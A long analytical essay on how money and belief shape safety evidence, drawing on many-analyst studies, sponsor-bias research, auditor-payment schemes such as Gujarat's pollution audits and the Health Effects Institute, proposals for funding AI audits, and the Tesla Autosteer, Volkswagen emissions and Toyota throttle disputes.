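Many critics have no client and little money at stake, but their beliefs might have a similar effect. *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022) reports a study in which 161 social scientists in 73 teams used the same international survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes such as pensions and health care. Each team first reproduced an earlier study that had mostly found no effect, then designed its own test and submitted the plan before running it. Everyone who finished became a co-author whatever they found, which removed the usual reward for a striking result.

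Seventy-one teams produced 1,253 estimates. A quarter of these were significantly negative, 17% were significantly positive, and the rest showed no clear effect. Of the teams' conclusions, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it, and 12 were that the data couldn't test it. Some teams submitted two conclusions. Neither expertise nor prior attitudes to immigration explained the differences in the teams' results. Breznau and colleagues catalogued more than a hundred features of the teams and their models, but couldn't explain 95% of the variance in the estimates.

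They called this massive variation. Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023) disputed that in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes*, calculating that 90% of the estimates lay within 0.037 standard deviations of zero. The teams largely agreed that the effect was tiny but differed over whether it was statistically significant, as even a trivial effect can be with tens of thousands of survey answers. In *Reply to Mathur et al*, Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke (2023) conceded that they should have paid more attention to the size of the effects.

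Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the teams were really testing several hypotheses, because they could choose among different measures of immigration and six policy areas. Engzell also objected that much of the variation lay within teams. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that differences between teams made up 11.2% of the variance and that the teams still reached conflicting conclusions.

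Both objections seem right about the estimates, but they do less to weaken the finding about conclusions, which are what most readers hear. The immigration question wasn't unusual, either. In April 2026, *Nature* published a project in which independent analysts reworked the data from 100 studies. All the analysts reached the original conclusion in only about a third of cases, although most reanalyses broadly supported the original claims, according to the Max Planck Institute's *Felix Rusche contributed as an analyst to a large-scale international replication study*. Experienced researchers disagreed as much as others did, and experiments held up better than observational studies. Crash records and side-effect reports are observational, so two honest analysts may well disagree about them, and a gap between a company's figure and a critic's isn't in itself evidence that either is biased.

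### Did the teams' politics matter after all?

Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalyzed the same experiment and reported that the researchers' beliefs had mattered. Before seeing any data, the researchers had stated whether they wanted immigration laws relaxed or made tougher. Borjas and Breznau classed 31 teams as pro-immigration, 31 as moderate and 9 as anti-immigration. After they adjusted for team size, skill, experience and academic discipline, the pro-immigration teams' estimates were clearly more positive than the anti-immigration teams', by the equivalent of moving from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all the estimates.

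Five modelling choices accounted for about two-thirds of this gap. The teams chose whether to merge the survey questions into one score, whether to count immigrants already living in a country or net arrivals, whether to model countries and years as separate levels, whether to use every country, and whether to include the 2016 survey. No single choice changed the results much, but combinations did. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations that gave the most negative results, and only pro-immigration teams used those that gave the most positive. Other participants, who graded descriptions of the models without seeing the results, gave both camps' models lower marks than the moderates' models.

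Borjas and Breznau argue that the 2022 paper missed this because its main analysis held the modelling choices constant. If belief affects results through those choices, holding them constant hides its effect, just as comparing smokers with non-smokers whose lungs are equally damaged would hide the effect of smoking. The argument is sound, but it doesn't resolve the contradiction. The 2022 paper also found no significant link in a simple comparison, and in the 2026 paper the three groups' unadjusted averages are close together, with the large gap appearing only after the adjustment for discipline.

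Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, criticized that adjustment. They could reproduce the published numbers, but they found that four teams were each alone in their disciplinary category. Adjusting for a category with only one team absorbs everything that team found, so the four teams' 80 estimates, which contradicted the hypothesis, did not affect the result. When Auspurg and Brüderl recoded the disciplines so that these teams counted, the effect was no longer statistically significant. They tried 84 models, and 81 showed no significant effect, according to *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*. The other three were Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and two close variants of it.

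Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, deny that they made a coding error and see no reason to correct anything. In a June version of the reply, they add that their critics have checked more than ten studies and found problems in all of them, which suggests to them that the critics are biased. The critics may be biased, but picking suspicious-looking papers to check would produce the same record. Their motives don't affect whether those four teams should count.

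Borjas and Breznau ran 883 variants of their own analysis and, using a lenient threshold, found an effect in 88% of them. Their critics found an effect in 3 of 84. Each side chose which models it considered reasonable. The result depends on how one codes four of the 71 teams, and only nine teams were on one side of the question, so it seems too fragile to rely on. Borjas and Breznau call it exploratory. The experiment is good evidence that analysts with no obvious reason to cheat reach different answers, but it does little to show that their politics explain which answers they reach.

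### Where a motive can get in

According to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), Lundh and colleagues list several ways a sponsor can influence a study, from the framing of the question to "spin" in the conclusions. None of these is unique to companies.

A driverless-taxi firm may ask how often its cars injure pedestrians, and a campaign group may ask how often they block fire engines. Both are fair questions, and both answers may be correct, but checking either study for errors won't reveal the question it left out. A convenient comparator is easier to spot because researchers have to name it, but a reader needs to know the field to see that a better one was available. The choice of model is even harder for outsiders to judge if, as in the immigration data, the result depends on a combination of choices that each look minor.

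Of the choices an analyst makes, when to stop leaves the least trace. Suppose a product makes no difference to safety, so that any reasonable model is equally likely to come out slightly favourable or slightly unfavourable. An analyst who wants a favourable result runs one model and stops if she gets it. If she doesn't, she wonders what went wrong and tries another, up to five in all. She ends with an unfavourable result only if all five are unfavourable, and the chance of that is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%, if the models are independent. A critic who does the same in the other direction also gets the result he wants 97% of the time. On average, each runs only about two models, so neither needs to have hidden many unwanted results, and both may sincerely believe they stopped when the analysis was right. Models of the same data tend to agree, so the real effect would be smaller.

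Borjas and Breznau suggest a benign explanation for their result, that research takes time and people stop looking once they have a finding that makes a good story. They couldn't test this explanation because the experiment did not record which models the teams had tried and dropped.

There is strong evidence that authors with a financial stake word their conclusions more favourably. A separate Cochrane review looked at systematic reviews, which summarise other people's studies. Those by authors with financial conflicts of interest were about twice as likely to reach conclusions favourable to the treatment (risk ratio 1.98), although the two studies that compared the actual results found no evidence of a difference. People who study industry bias can overstate too. Lisa Bero, the senior author of the 2017 sponsorship review, said it provided "definitive evidence" that industry funding biases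 drug studies, but the review rates its evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

### Critics and unpaid analysts

The sponsorship studies don't measure critics' bias separately, because they compare industry funders with all others, including government agencies, universities and campaign groups. If some of those other funders are biased against the products they study, their bias accounts for part of the 1.27.

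Some evidence suggests that people without company money have biases of their own. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pooled 49 animal studies and found that those without industry funding reported larger benefits. One possible reason is that academics need striking results to publish, while a company deciding whether to pay for human trials loses money if its animal data overstate the benefit. The industry studies were still more likely to draw favourable conclusions (95% against 75%), though that difference was of borderline significance. This evidence covers only one class of drug, in animals, and the academics were overstating a benefit, so it doesn't show that they would overstate a danger.

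Murrie's experiment is more direct evidence about critics who pay experts, such as claimants' lawyers, because it found that experts' scores depended on which side in court they were working for. An expert hired to say that a product is dangerous probably feels much the same pull as one hired to say that it's safe.

The evidence is thinnest on how belief affects the results of unpaid campaigners and worried academics. Researchers can tell an expert which side has hired her, but they can't assign her a cause to believe in, so studies of belief have to compare people who already differ in other ways. The result of the best such study so far, on immigration, depends on how one codes four teams. Readers have experimental grounds for discounting a hired expert's figure, whichever side hired her. It is also reasonable to discount a volunteer's figure for conviction, but nobody has measured by how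 much.

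## Which ways of paying for analysis keep it honest?

The forensic experts in Murrie's study leaned towards the side that hired them, but somebody has to pay for analysis. A payer's influence depends mainly on who chooses the analyst, who can cut off the money, and which answer would benefit the payer. These tests apply to developers, their critics and bodies that call themselves independent.

### When a company hires its own auditor

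In the auditee-pays model, the organisation being checked pays its own auditor. This model does badly on all three tests because the company picks the auditor, can drop it the next year, and gains from a clean report. It is also the normal arrangement. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote that in every audit market they knew of, the audited party hires the auditor directly.

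They tested an alternative in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory in the study hired a private firm, which had to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the air and wastewater, and report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. To limit conflicts of interest, the court required audit teams to be recertified every two years and barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years running. A firm that filed false reports could lose its licence.

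These safeguards didn't work. Regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

The researchers and the regulator changed the system for a random half of 473 factories in 2009 and 2010. They assigned each one an auditor at random and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, typically within two weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees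 per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The other factories kept the old system. Late in the second year, the colleges made surprise visits to some of them too, so the researchers could compare reported with actual pollution under both systems.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit for airborne dust, and they put 73% just below it (between 75% and 100% of the limit). The colleges found only 19% in that band and 59% over the limit. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose one in that band, because it passes without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, the compliance rate was 29 percentage points higher in the audits than in the re-checks.

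The new system cut this false compliance by about 80% but didn't end it. Auditors still put 39% of dust readings in the narrow band, compared with 14% in the re-checks. In the second year, 15 firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come from recruiting more honest firms.

Factories responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of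 cases where it was above ten times the limit, so the worst polluters had the most to fear from an honest report. The size of the average reduction is less certain, because capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves it.

The experiment can't show which change was responsible, because the researchers introduced them as a package and had too few factories to test each one separately. The changes also probably depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor can take a higher fee and still invent numbers. If the factory still chooses the auditor, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with re-checks. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just as accuracy pay began, which suggests that accuracy pay had an effect of its own. But the researchers didn't randomise that change,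 so something else could have caused the jump.

The Gujarat experiment is good evidence for central payment combined with random assignment and surprise re-measurement, but it is little evidence for central payment alone, which audit reformers sometimes treat as the whole remedy. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the re-checkers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

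Credit ratings allow a similar comparison. Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and some charge the borrower while others charge investors. Strobl and Xia (2011), whose work Duflo and colleagues summarise, compared the ratings that one agency of each kind gave to the same companies. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by borrowers plausibly had more business at stake.

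A gap alone would prove little, because the agencies may use different methods or the investor-paid one may be too pessimistic. But the gap grows with the money at stake, which is harder to explain unless the money has some effect. Still, this isn't an experiment, and companies that bring an agency more business may differ in other ways. Duflo and colleagues also cite Griffin and Tang (2011), who studied a single agency and found that its internal monitoring team judged complex debt more accurately than its more business-minded ratings team did. The difference between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

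### Who else can pay

The table applies the three tests to the main alternatives. Real organisations often mix them.

| Who pays | Who chooses the analyst | Who can cut the money | Answer that suits the payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company under review | The company | The company | The product is safe |
| Companies, through a regulator's fees | The law | The legislature | The product is safe, and quickly |
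| Insurers | The insurers' institute | Member insurers | Whatever predicts and reduces claims |
| Philanthropists | The donor, or a body the donor supports | The donor | Depends on the donor's beliefs |
| Taxpayers, through a government laboratory | Officials | Ministers and the legislature | Whatever supports current policy |
| Litigants | Each side's lawyers | The same lawyers | Whatever wins the case |
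| Campaign donors | The campaign | The donors | Usually, the product is dangerous |
| An industry pool | The fund's managers | The companies, if payment is voluntary | The product is safe |
| Opposed sponsors together | A board both sides accept | Either sponsor | The sponsors disagree |

Since 1992 drug companies have paid user fees that help fund reviews by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medicines can go on sale. As in the auditee-pays model, the company under review pays, but it can't shop around for a friendlier reviewer, and it owes the fee even if the FDA rejects its drug. The industry does have influence as a group, because Congress must renew the fee programme every five years and the FDA first negotiates with the industry over targets such as review speed. Companies therefore have more influence over the pace of review than over any single verdict,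 although a reviewer in a hurry may also miss a harm.

US car insurers and their trade associations fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which crash-tests cars and has studied Waymo's driverless taxis. Carmakers don't choose it and can't defund it. Insurers benefit when people drive cars that crash less, and they can use their claims records to check whether highly rated cars do better on the road. I expect this to be one of the more reliable arrangements, at least for ordinary crashes.

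Insurers' interests don't fully match the public's, though. A bumper that is cheaper to repair saves them money without protecting anyone, and they have less reason to study harms their policies don't cover.

Philanthropists have no product to sell, but they can still care about the answer. People who fund research on AI risk often do so because they believe the risk is large. An evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, relies on donations instead of developers' fees, but a long run of reassuring findings might lead some donors to give elsewhere. Several donors who disagree with each other would reduce this pressure.

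No company can dismiss a government laboratory, but a new minister can close it or change its priorities. A government may also want a domestic industry to grow, or to justify rules it has already made.

Funding from litigants and campaign groups does about as badly on the three tests as the auditee-pays model. Lawyers choose their experts, can stop using them, and want to win. They can also consult several experts and call only the most helpful one, which is another form of selective reporting. In court, at least, everyone knows who hired the expert, and the other side can cross-examine her. A campaign group that commissions a study also chooses the analyst, and its donors may stop giving if the product is found to be safe.

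### An institute with opposed sponsors

The Health Effects Institute (HEI), a Boston nonprofit, typically gets half its core funding from vehicle makers and half from their regulator, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The two often want different answers. A 1977 law required vehicle makers to test the health effects of their vehicles' exhaust, but they were on poor terms with the EPA. Greenbaum (2022) describes the result as "dueling, defensive science" in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*. The two sides launched HEI in 1980 to produce research that both could trust.

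At the Health Effects Institute (HEI), neither side picks the researchers. The industry and the head of the EPA agree on the members of HEI's board, who can't be current employees of sponsors, according to *Producing Credible Science for Decisions*, Greenbaum's 2012 testimony to Congress. Without needing the sponsors' approval, the board appoints one committee to select and oversee studies and another to review the results. Sponsors can suggest research priorities. HEI publishes all its results, whether or not they show harm, and takes no position on policy. Greenbaum was HEI's president, so his praise for the system is weaker evidence than what HEI did when its sponsors disagreed.

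That happened in the late 1990s. The Harvard Six Cities Study had followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least. A larger American Cancer Society study, of about 552,000 adults, found a 17% difference for fine particles, the smallest soot and dust. In 1997 the EPA relied partly on these studies to set new limits on fine particles. Down To Earth's *Drive against diesel* recounts how the American Petroleum Institute and other industry groups attacked them. Critics wanted the raw data, but the researchers had promised participants confidentiality and refused to give the records to industry lawyers. The EPA negotiated a compromise that sent the data to HEI, according to Truckinginfo's *New Diesel Research Said to Vindicate EPA*.

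The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) describes how the institute chose the analysts. An expert panel considered 13 teams, looking for conflicts of interest such as advocacy over the new limits or close collaboration with the original researchers. It picked a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The institute presented the analysis plan for public comment in 1998. The original researchers supplied data and answered questions but took no part in the reanalysis.

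Krewski's team checked a sample of the records, found few errors, and reproduced the results almost exactly, finding that death rates differed by 28% in the Six Cities Study and 18% in the Cancer Society study. The team then tried many other models. The link between fine particles and deaths persisted, but it weakened when the team allowed for similarities between neighbouring cities and when it included sulphur dioxide, another pollutant. In the Six Cities data, the link fell substantially but remained statistically significant when the team accounted for the decline in particle levels. The team concluded that more than one pollutant might be contributing to the deaths.

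The main finding was unwelcome to the companies that supplied half of HEI's money. Two years later, a correction went in their favour. HEI-sponsored scientists found that they had overstated the effect in a different soot study and halved their estimate from a 0.4% to a 0.2% rise in deaths for each 10-microgram increase in particles (Los Angeles Times, 2002). Two cases aren't many, but an institute controlled by one sponsor would be unlikely to publish both findings.

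The EPA accepted the reanalysis, and one of its senior scientists, Lester Grant, said the research "very substantially" confirmed the original findings, according to California Healthline's *EPA Study Review Links Soot to Early Deaths*. Committed opponents didn't accept it. A column in Fox News' *The EPA's Secret Science* objected that volunteers had collected the Cancer Society data by questioning friends and neighbours, and that nobody had verified the answers. The complaint was reasonable, and reanalysing the same answers couldn't fully resolve it. In *The Debate over Clean Air* (2001), the Competitive Enterprise Institute promoted its own study, which argued that the evidence didn't yet show fine particles to be a serious threat.

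The dispute over access to the data returned two decades later, in January 2021, when the EPA issued a rule that gave less weight to important studies whose underlying data weren't public. Public health experts were particularly worried about its effect on these two studies, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. Jones reported in *A Federal Judge Ditches EPA's Science Transparency Rule* that a federal judge scrapped the rule within weeks. Even a careful independent reanalysis hadn't settled whether regulators should rely on data that the public can't see.

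The Health Effects Institute (HEI) is still running, and its *HEI Annual Report 2025* lists the EPA and many vehicle and engine makers as sponsors. Its other supporters now include the American Petroleum Institute, which had attacked the original studies. But HEI is still vulnerable on the second test, because either the EPA or the companies can cut their contributions. The EPA awarded it $25 million for 2015–2020, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). The award for the five years from September 2025 is $15 million, according to grant records on HigherGov, which is 40% less before inflation. If the companies don't reduce their payments too, industry will provide a larger share of HEI's funding, and if they do, HEI will have much less to spend.

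### Proposals for AI

Organisations that assess AI models generally rely on a mix of philanthropy and payments from AI companies, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests replacing direct payments with a pooled AI Assessment Fund. Leading companies might each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, which the paper estimates at roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would select and pay the assessors and rotate them so that none became too attached to one company.

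Five companies paying within that range would raise $50 million to $250 million. The UK's AI Security Institute, one of the largest public bodies in the field, has about £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. So money probably wouldn't be the main obstacle if the companies agreed to pay.

The fund would do well on the first test, because no company would choose its own assessor, but less well on the other two. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to start the fund, and a company that contributes voluntarily can stop after a bad report. A compulsory levy would prevent that. The contributors would also share an interest in reassuring findings, whereas HEI's main sponsors often want different answers. Koivula and Tlaie would allow philanthropic contributions, and a large enough share from donors or governments might add some of the opposing interests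 the fund would otherwise lack.

The plan also lacks Gujarat's random re-checks. The fund could add them by paying a second team to repeat a random fifth of the tests without warning. This would work well for tests with a clear score, such as how often a model gives instructions for making a weapon, but less well for judgements about whether a model could cause a catastrophe. Two teams might agree on such a judgement because both made the same mistake, and no instrument can measure the true answer, whereas the engineering colleges could measure dust directly.

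In an appendix, Brundage and colleagues discuss several others who could pay for audits: insurers, regulators through a pool they administer, businesses that use AI in high-stakes work, or the whole industry through a levy. They think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention because both have better reasons than a developer to want an accurate answer. But they say there is little evidence on how well these funding arrangements work, and recommend research before anyone settles on one.

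That caution seems right, especially about insurers. Car insurers see many claims every year and soon learn if they have misjudged a risk. An AI insurer could learn about common failures in the same way, such as faulty code that costs a customer money. But it would see almost no claims for catastrophes, and a catastrophe could cost far more than it was able to pay. Its incentive to estimate such risks accurately is therefore weaker than it looks. Business customers, similarly, will pay to find faults that hurt them but have less reason to look for dangers to everyone else. A pool run by a regulator comes closest to what worked in Gujarat, if the regulator also assigns the auditors and re-checks their work.

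The people making these proposals have interests too. Koivula works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, and Tlaie at SaferAI, which develops ways to measure AI risk. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could win contracts if auditing expanded. Readers can check their arguments against evidence such as the Gujarat experiment, whose researchers had no AI product or campaign to promote.

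Even when someone else pays for evaluations, developers keep some leverage because evaluators need access to models before release. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may soften their findings to avoid losing that access. A fund that pays evaluators can't force a company to let them in. Gujarat's regulator could close a factory that failed to submit an audit, yet each year about 30% of the factories under the new system didn't submit one.

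## What can outsiders find out when the company holds the data?

Even an honest, well-paid analyst needs evidence to work from, and companies differ greatly in how much they release about their products. The amount they release determines which errors an outsider can catch.

### Levels of access

| What the outsider gets | What the outsider can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Headline totals, such as "40% fewer crashes" | The arithmetic, and the comparator if the company names it | Whether the counts are right, and which results the company left out |
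| Reports that the law requires | How many events crossed the legal severity threshold | Usually the exposure, and anything the company may redact |
| Individual-level data | Most of the analyst's choices, because the outsider can redo the calculation | Events that nobody recorded, and false entries |
| Sealed inspection of software or internal files | How the product works, including faults that have not yet hurt anyone | Little from the inspector, but most of the evidence from everyone else |

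Mandatory reports are often less useful than they sound. The federal crash reports on automated cars omit mileage, and companies can redact much of what the reports contain. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two US deaths involving Teslas that were stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla redacted the reasons from its reports, and the Dutch file on the system's approval is also sealed.

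Suing for the data only sometimes helps outsiders. The Washington Post sued the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, for its records on driver-assistance crashes. According to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026), a judge ruled in March 2026 that the agency could withhold Tesla's system versions and crash descriptions but had improperly redacted what other manufacturers reported.

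Sealed inspection gives one outsider the best view and everybody else almost none. The public has to trust the inspector, much as it would otherwise have to trust the company. (The redaction rights that some AI companies hold over evaluators' reports create a milder form of this problem.)

An outsider can also ignore the company's data, buy the product and test it. That works for harms that show up quickly.

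### Suing for the spreadsheet

In May 2016 a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a truck crossing a Florida highway, and the Tesla's driver died. NHTSA investigated and found no defect. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), which closed the case, added that Teslas' crash rate "dropped by almost 40 percent after Autosteer installation". Autosteer is the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane. The agency calculated the figure from Tesla's records of mileage and airbag deployments but published neither the number of crashes nor the number of miles.

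Quality Control Systems, a small statistics firm in Maryland, asked for the data in February 2017. NHTSA said it expected to reply by mid-April but didn't, and the firm sued in June. The agency didn't tell the firm until July that it had refused the request, saying disclosure was likely to cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". After a court ruled against the agency, the government released the spreadsheet in November 2018, 641 days after the request. The firm published its findings in *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019).

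To compare crash rates before and after Autosteer, an analyst needs each car's mileage when Autosteer was installed. Tesla supplied two odometer readings, the last before installation and the first after. They matched for only 5,714 of the 43,781 cars. For most of the others, one or both readings were missing, or the two were many miles apart.

| Installation mileage | Cars | Airbag crashes before | Million miles before | Airbag crashes after | Million miles after |
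|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known exactly | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| Somewhere between two readings | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| Only the later reading exists | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| Neither reading exists | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |
| All cars, including 135 others | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 | 192 | 235.9 |

NHTSA divided total crashes by total miles in the bottom row, which gives 1.33 crashes per million miles before Autosteer and 0.81 after, a fall of 39%. But 18 of the "before" crashes involved cars for which the agency had counted no "before" miles, which inflated the earlier rate. Without those crashes, the fall is 22%.

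The cars in the second row are an even bigger problem. They covered about 59 million miles between their two readings, and NHTSA left out all of those miles. If the cars drove them all before getting Autosteer, this group's crash rate rose by about 60% after installation. If they drove them all afterwards, it fell by about 77%. The records can't show which is closer to the truth.

Only the first row has complete mileage, and its crash rate rose by 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. The data don't show that Autosteer causes crashes. The group is 13% of the fleet and wasn't chosen at random. With 32 crashes before and 64 after, the 95% interval for the rise, which accounts only for chance, is about 4% to 140%. Quality Control Systems also fitted a statistical model in which cars that drove further were less likely to crash. It acknowledged that this odd result might mean that even these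 records were too inaccurate to use. Another possible explanation is that cars stop accumulating miles while they are in the repair shop.

Both sides' calculations also rely on data that cover only cars that eventually got Autopilot, so any car destroyed in a crash before then is missing. Airbag crashes write off many cars, yet 83 of the 86 cars in the data that crashed before installation went back on the road. The worst early crashes are therefore probably missing, which would make Autosteer look more dangerous than it is. But some of the early miles were driven before the cars had automatic braking and collision warnings, which would make Autosteer look safer than it is. The firm pointed out that NHTSA could have asked for data on the same models without Autopilot as a natural comparison.

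According to Autocar's *Tesla Autosteer ability to reduce accidents challenged by report*, Tesla replied that the firm had discarded the data from all but 5,714 cars, and that these accounted for about 0.5% of the miles Teslas had driven by 2019. The first complaint is a fair objection to the 59% figure, but the second is irrelevant because miles driven after 2016 can't fix a flawed claim about data from 2016.

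Quality Control Systems said that nobody had paid for the lawsuit or the report and that it had no financial interest in Tesla or its competitors. But in 2011 it wrote *Consumer Complaints and Warranty Repairs in NASA-NHTSA's Toyota Study of Unintended Acceleration* for Safety Research & Strategies, a consultancy that has worked with lawyers suing carmakers. This history matters less because the Autosteer spreadsheet is now public and anyone can redo the calculations.

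NHTSA had backed away from its figure even before it released the data. In May 2018 it called the analysis a "cursory comparison" that "did not assess the effectiveness of this technology" (Insurance Journal, 2018). This settles the dispute over the 40% figure, which is worthless, but we still don't know whether Autosteer prevented crashes. The insurers' Highway Loss Data Institute, whose findings Quality Control Systems cites, found 13% fewer collision claims with Autopilot enabled but no significant change in injury claims. In a later investigation, NHTSA found a pattern of avoidable Autopilot crashes involving visible hazards, but that pattern doesn't give a crash rate.

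### Measuring the exhaust on the road

The engineers who caught Volkswagen never saw its software. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), an environmental research group funded largely by charitable foundations, wanted tests of diesel cars sold in the United States. Diesels in Europe were emitting more nitrogen oxides on the road than in the laboratory, and American limits were stricter. *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016) reports that the ICCT hoped to show European lawmakers that low emissions were feasible. Finding that the cars were clean would therefore have helped the ICCT's cause.

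Carder's team at West Virginia University proposed a budget of about $194,000 with several options, and the ICCT awarded it $69,387, which paid for tests of three cars. The team drove them around Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco with portable measuring equipment on board, and drove one nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. California's air regulator tested two of the cars in its own laboratory, which let the team check the portable equipment against the regulator's instruments.

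*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) refers to the cars as A, B and C. They were a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW. On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides and the Passat 5 to 20 times. In the laboratory, the Jetta emitted about half the limit and the Passat about a third. The BMW met the limit on every road route except a hilly one, where it emitted about ten times the limit.

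Cold engines usually pollute more than warm ones. The road tests all used warm engines and the laboratory test included a cold start, so the cars should have polluted less on the road, not more. But the report didn't accuse anybody of cheating, and it warned readers not to generalise from three cars. The ICCT (2014) soon published a study of 15 diesel cars over 6,400 km, which included the American results. Most of its European data came from members of the working group revising the EU's test rules.

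The team presented its results in San Diego in spring 2014. Few journalists noticed, but EPA staff were in the audience, according to CarAdvice's *How a university team revealed Volkswagen's emissions testing defeat device in 2014*. Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall that December. California's regulator tested the repaired cars and still found too much pollution, and the two agencies made clear they wouldn't approve the company's 2016 diesels without an explanation. On 3 September 2015 Volkswagen's engineers admitted using a "defeat device", software that recognised an official test and turned up the emissions controls for it. According to the ICCT, half a million affected cars were sold in the United States.

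This dispute ended the most decisively of the four because the company confessed. The road tests proved something was wrong, but they couldn't show why. It took a regulator that could keep cars off the market to get the explanation. The official laboratory figures were correct measurements of how the cars behaved during a test, but they were no guide to how the cars behaved anywhere else.

The university had its own interests. Carder and colleagues call themselves "diesel guys" and insist that the problem was Volkswagen, not the diesel engine. Their sympathy for diesel is a reason to be careful with their broader claim that clean diesel works, especially since one mostly compliant BMW is weak evidence for it. But that sympathy doesn't cast doubt on their measurements, which other teams could repeat by renting the same models.

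Few safety numbers are as easy to check as a car's emissions. Those can be measured in under an hour of driving, so testing three cars was enough to expose a huge discrepancy. Measuring a fatal crash rate takes hundreds of millions of miles, which is more than any critic can drive.

### Two readings of Toyota's software

Starting in 2009, Toyota recalled millions of cars because floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal or the pedal itself could stick. Some drivers said neither problem explained why their cars had sped up. They suspected the electronic throttle, which uses software instead of a cable to connect the pedal to the engine. Toyota's code was a trade secret, so outsiders could not check it for faults.

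NHTSA commissioned NASA to examine Toyota's electronic throttle control system. In a U.S. Department of Transportation announcement in February 2011, NASA's lead engineer said the team had found "no evidence" that an electronic malfunction had caused large unintended accelerations. The transport secretary, Ray LaHood, went beyond NASA's conclusion by saying there was no electronic cause, "Period", as IEEE Spectrum's *NASA can't find unintended acceleration causes in Toyota's electronic throttle control system* recounts. NASA's report, *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation*, cautioned that not finding proof of a fault did not vindicate the system, because no realistic amount of testing could show that such complex software was free of errors.

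Outsiders had trouble judging even the narrower finding. Safety Research & Strategies (2011) complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to work out how NASA had reached its conclusions. The firm had a stake in the matter, but the government had redacted the report, and much of the text was still blacked out in the less redacted version it released in April 2011. Belt (2012), in *A Detailed Electronic Mechanism for Sudden Unintended Acceleration*, read some of the hidden passages by copying them into a Word document.

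Lawyers suing Toyota then got access to the code through the courts. Their expert, Michael Barr, specialized in the software that runs inside machines. He and his colleagues studied the code for about 18 months, far longer than NASA had, in a guarded room with no internet connection. In October 2013 he testified in Oklahoma about a 2005 Camry that had crashed in 2007. The crash injured the driver, Jean Bookout, and killed her passenger.

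Barr told the jury that changing a single bit in the car's memory could shut down the part of the software that controlled the throttle. The same part ran several of the safety checks, so they could fail along with it. Tests on real cars showed that the driver could then lose control of the throttle. Barr also said the 2005 Camry had no hardware protection against such memory errors, although NASA had believed it did, based on what Toyota had told it. If he was right, NASA had dismissed some possible faults because of a false assumption it hadn't been able to check.

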